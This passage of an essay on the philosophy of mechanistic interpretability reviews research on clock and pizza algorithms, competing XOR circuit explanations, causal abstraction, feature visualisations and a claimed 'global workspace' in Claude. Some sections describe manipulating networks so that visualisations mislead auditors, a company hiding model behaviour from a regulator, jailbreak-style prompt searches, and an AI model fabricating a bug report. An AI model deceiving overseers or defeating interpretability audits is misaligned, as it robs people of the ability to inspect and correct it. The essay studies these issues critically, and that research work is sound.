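*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 5, for example, only 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 and 2 when divided by 3. A neuron whose activity repeats every three numbers can't distinguish 2 from 5, and one whose activity repeats every two numbers can't distinguish 1, 3 and 5, but together they can single out 5.

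A prime number such as 59 can't be divided up like this. But a neuron's activity still rises and falls in a wave, so it responds to a limited set of numbers near the wave's peaks. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different sets, and the right answer is the one they all support. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to give the right answer a reasonable lead grows only with the logarithm of *p*, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. In networks with one to four layers, they could usually replace first-layer neurons with ideal waves without reducing accuracy.

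They also extend the idea to shuffles, but the extension relies on Stander and colleagues' coset account, which Wu and colleagues had found incomplete. They can't explain why some networks use only a few frequencies when similar ones use all of them, and they ask whether those networks learn something everyone has missed.

Their result doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because a clock still multiplies coordinates and a pizza still averages points. Whether the two networks run the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. The algorithm is the same if the description mentions only that several waves together pick out the answer, but different if it includes how each network combines *a* and *b*. A more detailed description would distinguish even two clocks that use different frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues draw a similar distinction between weak universality, where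 networks follow the same general principles, and strong universality, where they learn the same features and circuits. They found evidence only for weak universality, since networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different representations.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines an interpretation only relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. At the most detailed level, the interpretation is the entire circuit, and only that exact circuit implements it. At the most abstract level, the interpretation specifies only inputs and outputs, so every network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs implements it.

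The paper also offers a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first finding out what that interpretation is. Researchers make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour they are studying. They check whether the activations of one network resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they can't tell the difference, the test gives a score close to 1.

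The researchers first tested the method on networks they had built to check, using six known procedures, whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures were based on sorting and two on counting. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, which suggests that the method can detect partial similarity. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, models in the GPT-2 family scored high with each other, as did models in the Pythia family, but the average between the two families was only 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The researchers did not test the method on clocks and pizzas.

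An ontic theorist can accept that sameness depends on the level of description, because experiments like those of Zhong and colleagues can still settle the question once someone has chosen a level. If two rival explanations at the same level passed every accepted test, it would be harder to say which is right.

But the epistemic view is more useful for choosing a level of explanation, because the networks don't determine which level people should use. Someone who wants to know why such different networks all learn to add with a few waves needs McCracken and colleagues' abstract description. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing some of its circles requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza, because a pizza fails first on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle.

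## Rival explanations that all pass the tests

Zhong and colleagues could distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm because the two produce different logits. Researchers who study circuits in language models rarely have two rival explanations this precise to compare. They usually have one explanation that has passed a set of tests, and other explanations might pass the same tests.

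Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a given network behaviour meets the field's own criteria. If so, the explanation is identifiable, a term from statistics. Suppose an economist knows that each worker's pay is a base wage plus a bonus, but sees only the totals. Many combinations of wage and bonus fit every payslip, so the base wage is not identifiable from these data. Méloux and colleagues knew of no paper on circuits that states the assumption that explanations are identifiable, but they found many that seem to make it, for instance by referring to "the circuit" for a task.

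### Searching a small network completely

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, so it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and only 18 connections, so the researchers could test every possible circuit.

The researchers tried both strategies they see in the field. One is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network and kept the 85 circuits that got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neuron's activations. The circuits had 536 such readings on average, or 45,543 in total.

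The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The researchers tested two algorithms and found both in the network, with 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks in which the researchers found at least one explanation, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Training a network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more functions made no clear further difference. The researchers also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

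### Matching an algorithm to a network

The algorithm-first strategy draws on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be mapped to the network's activations so that interventions on the two have corresponding effects. Researchers test this with a form of patching. They run both the algorithm and the network on one input, the source, and record the value of a variable and of the activations that supposedly carry it. They then run both on another input, the base, but overwrite the variable and the activations with the recorded values.

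In the XOR example, let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). The algorithm normally outputs 1 for the base. But if its variable for "both inputs are 1" takes the value it had on the source, the algorithm outputs 0. If a certain neuron carries this variable, overwriting its activation should also change the network's output to 0. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of inputs on which the two outputs agree:

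$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{Alg}_{b \leftarrow s} = \text{Net}_{b \leftarrow s}\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of possible inputs, and $b \leftarrow s$ means a run on the base *b* with the value from the source *s*. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source. All 159 matches had an IIA of 1, the highest score. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction also requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states or include a causal reason for leaving some out.

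How much the test proves also depends on which mappings researchers allow. Most use linear mappings, which roughly means looking for a variable along a direction in activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a mapping exists between any network and any algorithm if mappings can be arbitrarily complex. They also trained complex mappings for language models with random weights, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The mappings reached an IIA of 100% even though these models could not do the task at all.

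A complex mapping can do this because it can perform the algorithm's work itself. Suppose a network has learned nothing, but its activations are different for every input. A mapping could identify the input from the activations and look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. For each intervention, it could also look up activations that happen to make the rest of the network give the required answer. The test result would be perfect, but the algorithm would be in the mapping, not the network.

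Researchers can guard against this by rejecting any type of mapping that also fits untrained networks. But simple mappings don't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues list several matches for one of their networks, even though each match assigns each variable to one neuron.

### What the rivals disagree about

The large totals don't show how much the explanations differ. In another network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 59 circuits with 114,230 readings, and they list all 24 readings of one circuit. These depend partly on where a researcher divides a neuron's activations into zeros and ones. The cut-offs they give for one neuron imply the following pattern:

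| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Value with a cut-off at −0.003 | Value with a cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | Between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron is a gate for "not both" with the lower cut-off and a gate for "neither" with the higher one. Both readings fit the activations because the neuron has three levels and a gate has only two values.

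Other readings differ only in cases that never occur. One later neuron could be an OR gate or could copy the first of its two inputs. These gates give different results only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. In these readings, the first input means "not both" and the second means "neither", so the network's own inputs would have to be both 1 and both 0 at once.

The circuit-first search checked only whether the gates fit the activations in normal runs. Patching would distinguish many of these readings. Suppose a researcher runs the circuit on (0, 0) but gives the neuron in the table its activation from (0, 1). Readings that use the lower cut-off still assign the neuron a value of 1, so they imply that the circuit still outputs 0. Readings that use the higher cut-off now assign it a value of 0, so they imply that the output changes to 1. At least one set of readings must be wrong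 about the output.

The algorithm-first search does include interventions of this kind, and it left far fewer candidates for the same network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four passed, with 12 matches between them. The two searches consider different sets of explanations, so the drop from 114,230 to 12 is not entirely due to the better test. But even the 12 overstate the disagreement. Two of the four formulas are

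$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big)$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". By a standard rule of logic, the second is the first with the ones and zeros swapped at the intermediate steps. The other two formulas are related in the same way, so only six of the matches differ in more than notation. All six place "both" in the same neuron. They differ about which of two other neurons carries "at least one", and about whether a neuron in the second layer already carries the answer. These claims could all be true together, if the network carries the same information in several places.

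In this case, most of the apparent rivals are either untested or parts of a single explanation. Nobody has shown that the same is true of the thousands of matches in the larger networks. Méloux and colleagues also report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments.

### Different circuits for the same job

Researchers can't list every possible explanation of a language model, but they can check whether a method keeps finding the same one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and the first five again, and then has to produce the sixth.

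The researchers varied only how common the words were, with four levels of frequency and a mixed condition. For each of the five conditions, they drew three fresh sets of words and ran a program that removes every connection whose loss barely changes the model's output. This produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from different levels shared 36.6% of their combined connections, while two from the same level shared only 38.5%. The low overlap between levels is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

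Despite these differences, the circuits performed much the same function. On average, a circuit was about as accurate on the test data for another run at the same level as on its own. The researchers then took the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. They also exchanged internal activations between sentences with rare and common words. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the exchanged activations at least 94% of the time, so the evidence for a common mechanism doesn't come only from the circuits.

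However, the circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but those found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Their program keeps or removes each connection at all positions in the text at once, so it could miss differences between positions.

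To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on two rules. A word at the start of the prompt told the model whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, each rule was disrupted by removing a different group of parts. The circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated runs with the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The methods can therefore detect two mechanisms in an artificial case, which makes their failure to find clearly separate ones in Pythia more informative.

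### One circuit for different jobs

The opposite problem arises when a circuit that passes its tests for one task would also pass them for others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five models for six tasks, including addition, science questions and sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts with the highest estimated influence on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the examples.

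They did this once with attention heads and whole multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) as the parts, and once with individual neurons inside the MLPs. The results were nearly opposite:

| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

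Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred across examples. On the Mary sentences, removing the neuron circuit made no difference. Features from sparse autoencoders, which Li and Subramani tried in one model, behaved much like neurons.

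Many of the parts that Li and Subramani found seem to be ones that the model needs for almost anything. In one Llama model, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were whole MLPs. Removing a car's battery stops the radio and the headlights, but this doesn't explain how the radio picks up a station. In the same way, these parts, like the "boring" features in Claude's addition, help explain why the model gives a sensible answer at all, but they do much less to explain why it answers "Mary" instead of "John".

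The figures in the table come from one method of estimating influence. A second method showed the same contrast but found different circuits. When both methods looked for circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task, their circuits overlapped by only 23%, whereas the circuits that the first method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. The circuits therefore depended more on the method than on the task, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that each method had discovered the task's circuit.

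### Circuits that stay the same

*Certified Circuits* offers a remedy for circuits that change with the example inputs. The method deletes examples at random, searches for a circuit with those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a part only if the part appears in nearly every run. If each example has a probability *p* of deletion and a part must appear in more than a share τ of the runs, the part is guaranteed to stay in the circuit after up to

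$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the examples, with 99.9% confidence. The brackets mean rounding down. The usual settings for image models, *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single added, deleted or replaced example. Other settings cover more.

On the Mary task, the certified circuit for GPT-2 small had 58% fewer connections than an ordinary one and still got every answer right. In image models, when the researchers repeated the search with different kinds of pictures, the certified circuits resembled each other more than the ordinary ones did, though both types varied widely with one set of pictures.

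*Certified Circuits* goes further and claims that its circuits provably reflect the target concept. The guarantee doesn't support this because, as with stable autoencoder features, every run shares the biases of one method, and another method could give a different result that is just as stable.

The accuracy figures for images don't support the claim either. On one set of difficult pictures, the full network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. But the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score for crocodiles. Also, a circuit that succeeds where the network fails does not explain what the network does with those pictures.

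### Whether there is only one ur-explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has exactly one ideal explanation, the ur-explanation, because an account that predicts the activations at every layer is unlikely to do so by luck. The XOR networks weaken this argument. If 24 conflicting readings fit a circuit's activations and at most one is right, at least 23 wrong readings fit, so a good fit of this kind is unsurprising even when the reading is wrong.

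Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that explanatory faithfulness is a stricter standard than these tests, which only require a reading to put each activation on the right side of a cut-off. The readings "not both" and "neither" don't predict that the neuron in the table has three levels, so they aren't fully faithful. An account that mentioned all three levels would be more faithful.

This reply excludes many rivals, but it doesn't secure a single ideal explanation of the kind Ayonrinde and Jaburi want. The more exactly an account matches the activations, the closer it comes to the full list of weights, which they don't want to count as a good explanation. The network has only one complete computation, so uniqueness holds at that level. But the ur-explanation is supposed to describe learned structures, and two shorter accounts can each be accurate while leaving out different details. To show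 that one of them is ideal, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would have to say which details matter, and they think this depends partly on the interpreter.

### How each side can respond

An ontic theorist can reply that the tests are too weak. A circuit that gives the right answers by itself has passed only a test of behavioural faithfulness, which we shouldn't expect to reveal a mechanism. Some of the 85 XOR circuits may also be copies of others with an idle connection added, and Craver's norm of relevance would exclude those. This reply is convincing when a further experiment would separate the rivals, as patching does for the two cut-offs, but less so when the better test has already been done and several accounts remain.

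A second possibility is that the network contains several mechanisms for the same job. The full explanation would then include all the circuits, so they wouldn't be rivals. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this but say that their results don't establish it. The program could also find different circuits because its results are noisy, or because it must choose between connections that can replace each other. To show that a model has separate mechanisms, researchers would have to remove several circuits individually and together.

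An ontic theorist might also say that the real mechanism is whatever all the successful accounts have in common. Taken literally, this doesn't work for connections. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Suppose that every road between two towns crosses a river, but each uses a different bridge. The stretches that all the roads share include no bridge, yet every journey needs one. Bayat Makou and colleagues got much better results from connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, these closed at least 99% of the gap in accuracy.

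A vote among circuits helps find important connections, but nothing in the network corresponds to a majority. More plausibly, the accounts share a description of what the parts do. Many of the common connections link heads that mark which word came before each word with heads that use these marks to find the earlier sequence and copy what followed. This description of the heads' roles can be true of the model no matter which of several interchangeable connections a program keeps.

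On the epistemic view, having several good representations of one thing is normal. Philosophers usually explain this by people's different purposes, but Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the type of simplification fixed. They mention a closer parallel in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They also suggest that researchers might accept any explanation that helps them predict and control a network.

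This works for accounts that agree about every intervention, since a researcher can then use whichever is more convenient. It doesn't work for the two cut-offs, because an engineer who relied on the wrong one would be surprised by the result. It also doesn't justify the complex mappings for untrained models, which make a network look as if it follows a clear and simple algorithm when it can't do the task. An epistemic theorist has to require accuracy to rule these mappings out, just as they do to rule out the stress theory of ulcers.

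### Not knowing and having nothing to know

When several explanations pass the tests, either one of them is right and researchers don't know which, or there is no further fact about which is right. A surveyor who hasn't measured two peaks doesn't know which is higher. But if a high ridge joins them, the surveyor could know the height of every point and still be unable to say whether they are one mountain or two, because that depends on how people use the word "mountain".

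In most sciences it is hard to tell these situations apart, because something unobservable might settle the matter. A network has no such hidden facts, so if two accounts disagree about the result of an intervention, researchers can carry it out and check. A large model allows too many interventions to try them all, so researchers may never resolve some of these disagreements. But if two accounts agree about every possible intervention, as the two formulas for XOR do once one allows for the swapped ones and zeros, nothing in the network could make one true and the other false.

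The ontic view can allow for this, since it requires facts about the mechanism but does not require a single correct way to divide it up. It is unknown whether the largest Pythia model has several independent routes for copying, but there is a fact to discover. If two sets of connections copy equally well and the intact model uses both, there is no further fact about which is "the" copying circuit.

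## How each view judges an interpretability result

When several explanations pass the tests, researchers still have to decide which to rely on. They can ask whether a result is true of the network and whether people can understand it. The claim that three heads in GPT-2 small copy names does well by both criteria. A complete record of the network's calculations is true, but nobody can follow it. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 is easy to follow but false of the network. Researchers could check that claim against an attribution graph, but they often have no such check and must rely on indirect signs that a result is true.

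### Clear pictures that mislead

Feature visualisations of image models can be intelligible but misleading. To make one, researchers start from an image of random noise and adjust it step by step until it activates one of the network's units as strongly as possible. If the final image looks like feathers, they may conclude that the unit detects feathers. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this conclusion is wrong.

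They started with the image classifier Inception-V1 and chose a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier that outputs *E* = 1 for photographs and *E* = 0 for synthetic images, and connected all three to a new unit *A*. In simplified form, the activation of *A* is

$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

where *k* is a large number and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For a photograph the first term is zero, so *A* = *F*. For a synthetic image the second term is zero, so *A* = *D*. A visualisation of *A* therefore shows a doughnut, although in photographs the unit ignores doughnuts and responds to feathers.

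When the researchers altered the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could make units display any pattern, including the Mona Lisa. A second design exploits the fact that visualisations activate units much more strongly than photographs do. With it, the researchers made all 512 units in one layer of another network show nearly the same image, with no loss of accuracy.

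The doughnut is a correct answer to which images activate *A* most strongly. It misleads only people who want to know what *A* does when the network classifies photographs. An ontic theorist can say that the visualisation shows a real property of *A*, but not one relevant to the explanandum.

Few people would build such a network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Visualisations scored about 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two thirds of the network, and scored higher only in the last third.

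Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They tested only units in the last layer, so their result doesn't directly discredit visualisations of the curve detectors in early layers of the same network. Other evidence supports those visualisations, including a copy of the circuit that one researcher built by hand.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on how well visualisations can predict a unit's activation. Suppose the activation ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows which images produce 0 and 1. Another image could still produce 0.1 or 0.9. Without strong further knowledge about the unit, no prediction method is guaranteed to do better than always guessing 0.5. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so visualisations could still be right in many cases. The researchers recommend using them to explore a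 network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other evidence, such as real images that activate the unit. They add that people can manipulate networks to make those real images misleading too.

### Agreement between methods

Researchers can also check whether different methods agree. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, start from the problem that nobody usually knows the correct explanation of a network's output, so nobody can compare a method's answer with it. They propose two criteria that don't require the correct answer. Under "explanatory robustness", different methods with the same goal must give consistent explanations of the same case. Under "explanation method robustness", a single method must treat similar cases alike. For two cases $z_i$ and $z_j$, each an input with its output, this means

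$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i), X(z_j)\big) < \delta$$

where *X*(*z*) is the method's explanation, *d*′ and *d* measure how far apart the cases and the explanations are, and researchers choose the tolerances ε and δ. Both criteria also require different explanations for clearly different cases, because a method that always gives the same answer would otherwise pass.

Popular methods have failed these tests. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output, but many of them looked very similar for trained networks and networks with random weights. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, but in some studies they rarely agreed. Li and Subramani's results and the tests on random transformers showed similar problems in research on circuits and autoencoders.

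Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations can all be wrong, but they consider both criteria necessary for trust. It is doubtful, though, that a trustworthy method must explain similar cases alike. In Geirhos and colleagues' altered network, two nearly identical images could fall on either side of the boundary that *E* draws between photographs and synthetic images. If *D* and *F* happened to be equally active, the network would produce the same output by different routes. A correct method would have to explain the two cases differently, so it would fail the criterion. Researchers could avoid this by considering the route when they judge whether cases are similar, but the route is what they are trying to find out.

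Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, doubt that all methods should meet the same standard. They sort methods by what their inventors assumed about explanations:

| Group | Assumption about explanations |
|---|---|
| Logical positivist | They exist, and people can know them completely |
| Contemporary realist | They exist, but people can study them only from a limited standpoint |
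| Interpretivist | They exist only in people's minds |
| Postmodern | Only relations and comparisons between cases exist |

Methods that examine individual neurons belong to the contemporary realist group. Four versions of a technique that traces a network's output back to its input fall into four different groups. Mattioli and colleagues infer that researchers who validate a method from one group by the standards of another risk contradicting the method's assumptions.

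This sorting depends largely on how the original papers argued for their methods. For example, one method counts as interpretivist partly because its inventors mostly showed that its images look convincing. But images designed to look convincing can still be right or wrong about which pixels mattered to the network. The sorting also doesn't justify the disagreement between SHAP and LIME, since both are in the contemporary realist group. Interpretivism is more extreme than the epistemic view, though the two may sound alike, because epistemic theorists such as Bechtel and Abrahamsen still require accuracy.

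### Networks with a known answer

Schuster and Boge do not settle how often robust explanations are correct, but suggest testing this on cases where researchers know the right explanation. Researchers can create such cases by planting a circuit in a network. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know the steps the network follows. The benchmark InterpBench uses networks trained to contain a chosen circuit. Researchers can then count how many of the planted parts an interpretability method finds and how many unrelated parts it includes.

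A failure on such a test is informative because the circuit was certainly there. Success is harder to interpret. Goworek and colleagues' results suggest that networks built from a program are easier to read than trained ones. Trained networks also have complications that a planted circuit may lack, such as heads with several roles and backups that compensate for damage, and these could mislead even a method that found every planted part.

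The planted program is also only one description of the network. If a method recovers an equivalent formula in different notation, like those for XOR, a fair benchmark has to count that formula as correct. None of these tests shows whether people understand what the method found.

### Scoring explanations by their virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a broader standard, the Explanatory Virtues Framework, which collects properties that philosophers of science have recommended for explanations. They hold that each of these virtues makes an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal. They divide the virtues into empirical ones, which depend on data, and theoretical ones, which don't.

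The table below sorts explanatory virtues by the two views of explanation. A virtue counts as ontic if assessing it requires comparing the explanation with the network, and as epistemic if it concerns the explanation's form or what people already believe.

| Virtue | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Makes the observed data probable | Ontic |
| Descriptiveness | Fits each observation taken singly | Ontic |
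| Co-explanation | Fits observations better together than singly | Ontic |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts new data, or helps with new tasks | Mixed |
| Causal-mechanistic form | Gives the steps from cause to effect without gaps | Mixed |
| Hard to vary | Any small change makes it worse | Mixed |
| Nomologicity | Appeals to general laws | Mixed |
| Precision | Rules out many possible results | Epistemic |
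| Power | Is precise about single observations | Epistemic |
| Unification | Connects different observations in its predictions | Epistemic |
| Prior | Is probable given background theory | Epistemic |
| Consistency | Contains no contradiction | Epistemic |
| Simplicity | Has few entities or a short description | Epistemic |
| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that could fail | Epistemic |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most of the virtues a formula. Co-explanation, for example, is

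$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

for an explanation *E* and observations $x_1$ to $x_n$. Suppose that according to *E*, two heads are each active on half of all sentences, and always on the same half. If both heads are active on a sentence, *E* gave that result a probability of 0.5. The two separate probabilities multiply to only 0.25, so *E* earns a co-explanation score of log 2 for connecting the heads.

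An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where Acc(*E*) is accuracy and *k*(*E*) is complexity. Someone could rescue the rule that GPT-2 small repeats the first name by adding an exception for each sentence where it fails. Each exception makes the rule more accurate but also longer, and the formula penalises the length.

*Evaluating Explanations* grades four methods on the virtues. The grades show how much weight a method gives to each virtue, not how often its results are true. Sorting activations into clusters gives simple, testable summaries but no causal steps. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and falsifiability, but their explanations may be too easy to vary, because some features hardly affect the output and researchers can always add more. Circuits also do well on both but poorly on unification, co-explanation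 and laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most favourable to compact proofs, like those for the card-shuffling networks. Jaburi helped develop those proofs, so an assessment from someone else would be useful.

In an appendix to their paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess the full record of a network's calculation on one input as an explanation. They find it accurate, precise, consistent, falsifiable and causal-mechanistic, but not simple, unifying, fruitful or nomological. It is also easy to vary, since small changes to single weights usually make no difference. They conclude that the record is a valid explanation but not a good one.

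This verdict conflicts with their claim that the virtues matter as signs of truth. The record contains every step of the calculation, so nobody needs a sign that it is true. If it is still a bad explanation, simplicity and the other virtues it lacks must be valuable for another reason. An epistemic theorist would say that these virtues help people understand, and Craver could say that they keep out irrelevant details.

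### Usefulness

Some researchers judge a result by what people can do with it. *Evaluating Explanations* calls this pragmatic utility and counts it as a kind of fruitfulness. For example, researchers have tested whether the features of sparse autoencoders help them remove knowledge from a model or build better classifiers. Mattioli and colleagues describe an approach in which people ignore the network's insides, search for prompts that make a chatbot break its rules, and learn from what works.

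An interpretability result can be useful without being true. For example, an engineer might find that adding a direction to a model's activations makes its answers more polite, even though the direction is mislabeled. If she can test the effect each time she uses the direction, she may not need an explanation.

Usefulness is a less reliable standard when people can't test the result in the case that matters. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a company that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator who relies on feature visualisations. The visualisations might have helped in every earlier audit, but that record would be worthless once a company had added a circuit to deceive the regulator. The regulator needs to know whether the visualisations are true of this network and to understand them well enough to act on them. In such cases, usefulness depends on truth and intelligibility,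 so it can't replace them as a standard.

### A global workspace in Claude

All these standards apply to a recent claim by Anthropic researchers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude has a small set of internal representations that function similarly to the "workspace" in global workspace theory. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that other processes can read. The paper takes no position on whether Claude's representations have anything to do with subjective experience.

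The researchers found these representations with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream at that layer affects the residual stream at the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *t* is the token position of the change, and *t*′ is that position or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Each word also has its own direction in activation space. The "J-space" part of an activation is the part that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce.

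When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8. The lens shows the word "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model answered 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials.

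The lens picks out directions because of their effect on the model's output, so we would expect them to influence that output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and tested whether the J-space has a special role in reasoning. They located each unspoken concept by another method and split its representation into a J-space part, which typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers held the relevant part of the J-space fixed.

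Other tasks didn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" as the model read a Spanish passage, the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

These experiments are good evidence that particular J-space directions carry intermediate steps in Claude's reasoning, but they don't yet show that the J-space is a single workspace. If many processes read from it, one swap should change the answers to many different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. But across 16 types of question, the predicted answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

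The boundaries of the proposed workspace are also uncertain. The lens shows little in the first third of the model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether there is little there to find or the lens fails to detect it. One experiment suggests the boundary is real. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names and measured the activations without the lens. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about the layer where the workspace seems to begin, they switched sharply from one country to the other.

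Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space supports flexible thinking but not automatic processing. They also suggest that one could define "automatic" as whatever doesn't depend on the J-space. With that definition, no experiment could refute the part of the claim about automatic processing. Researchers can test that part only if they decide which tasks are automatic before they run the experiment.

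The word "workspace" makes the results easier to grasp but also suggests things the paper doesn't claim. According to the theory, separate processors in the brain compete for entry to the workspace, which broadcasts back to them in loops. The paper does not show that Claude has such processors, and the broadcasting it describes happens in a single pass through the layers.

Anthropic's summary for general readers simplifies further by saying that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without its J-space. In the paper, removing the most active J-space directions reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero at the highest setting, and it harmed translation and summarising. But the model did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

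### What each view would require

The workspace account has led to a new training method, which offers a test of the account's usefulness. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when interrupted during a task and asked for them, then tested it on tasks without interruptions. On a test of whether it would admit that an earlier bug report was fabricated, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method is promising whether or not Claude has a workspace, since training on honest text might improve honesty for other reasons.

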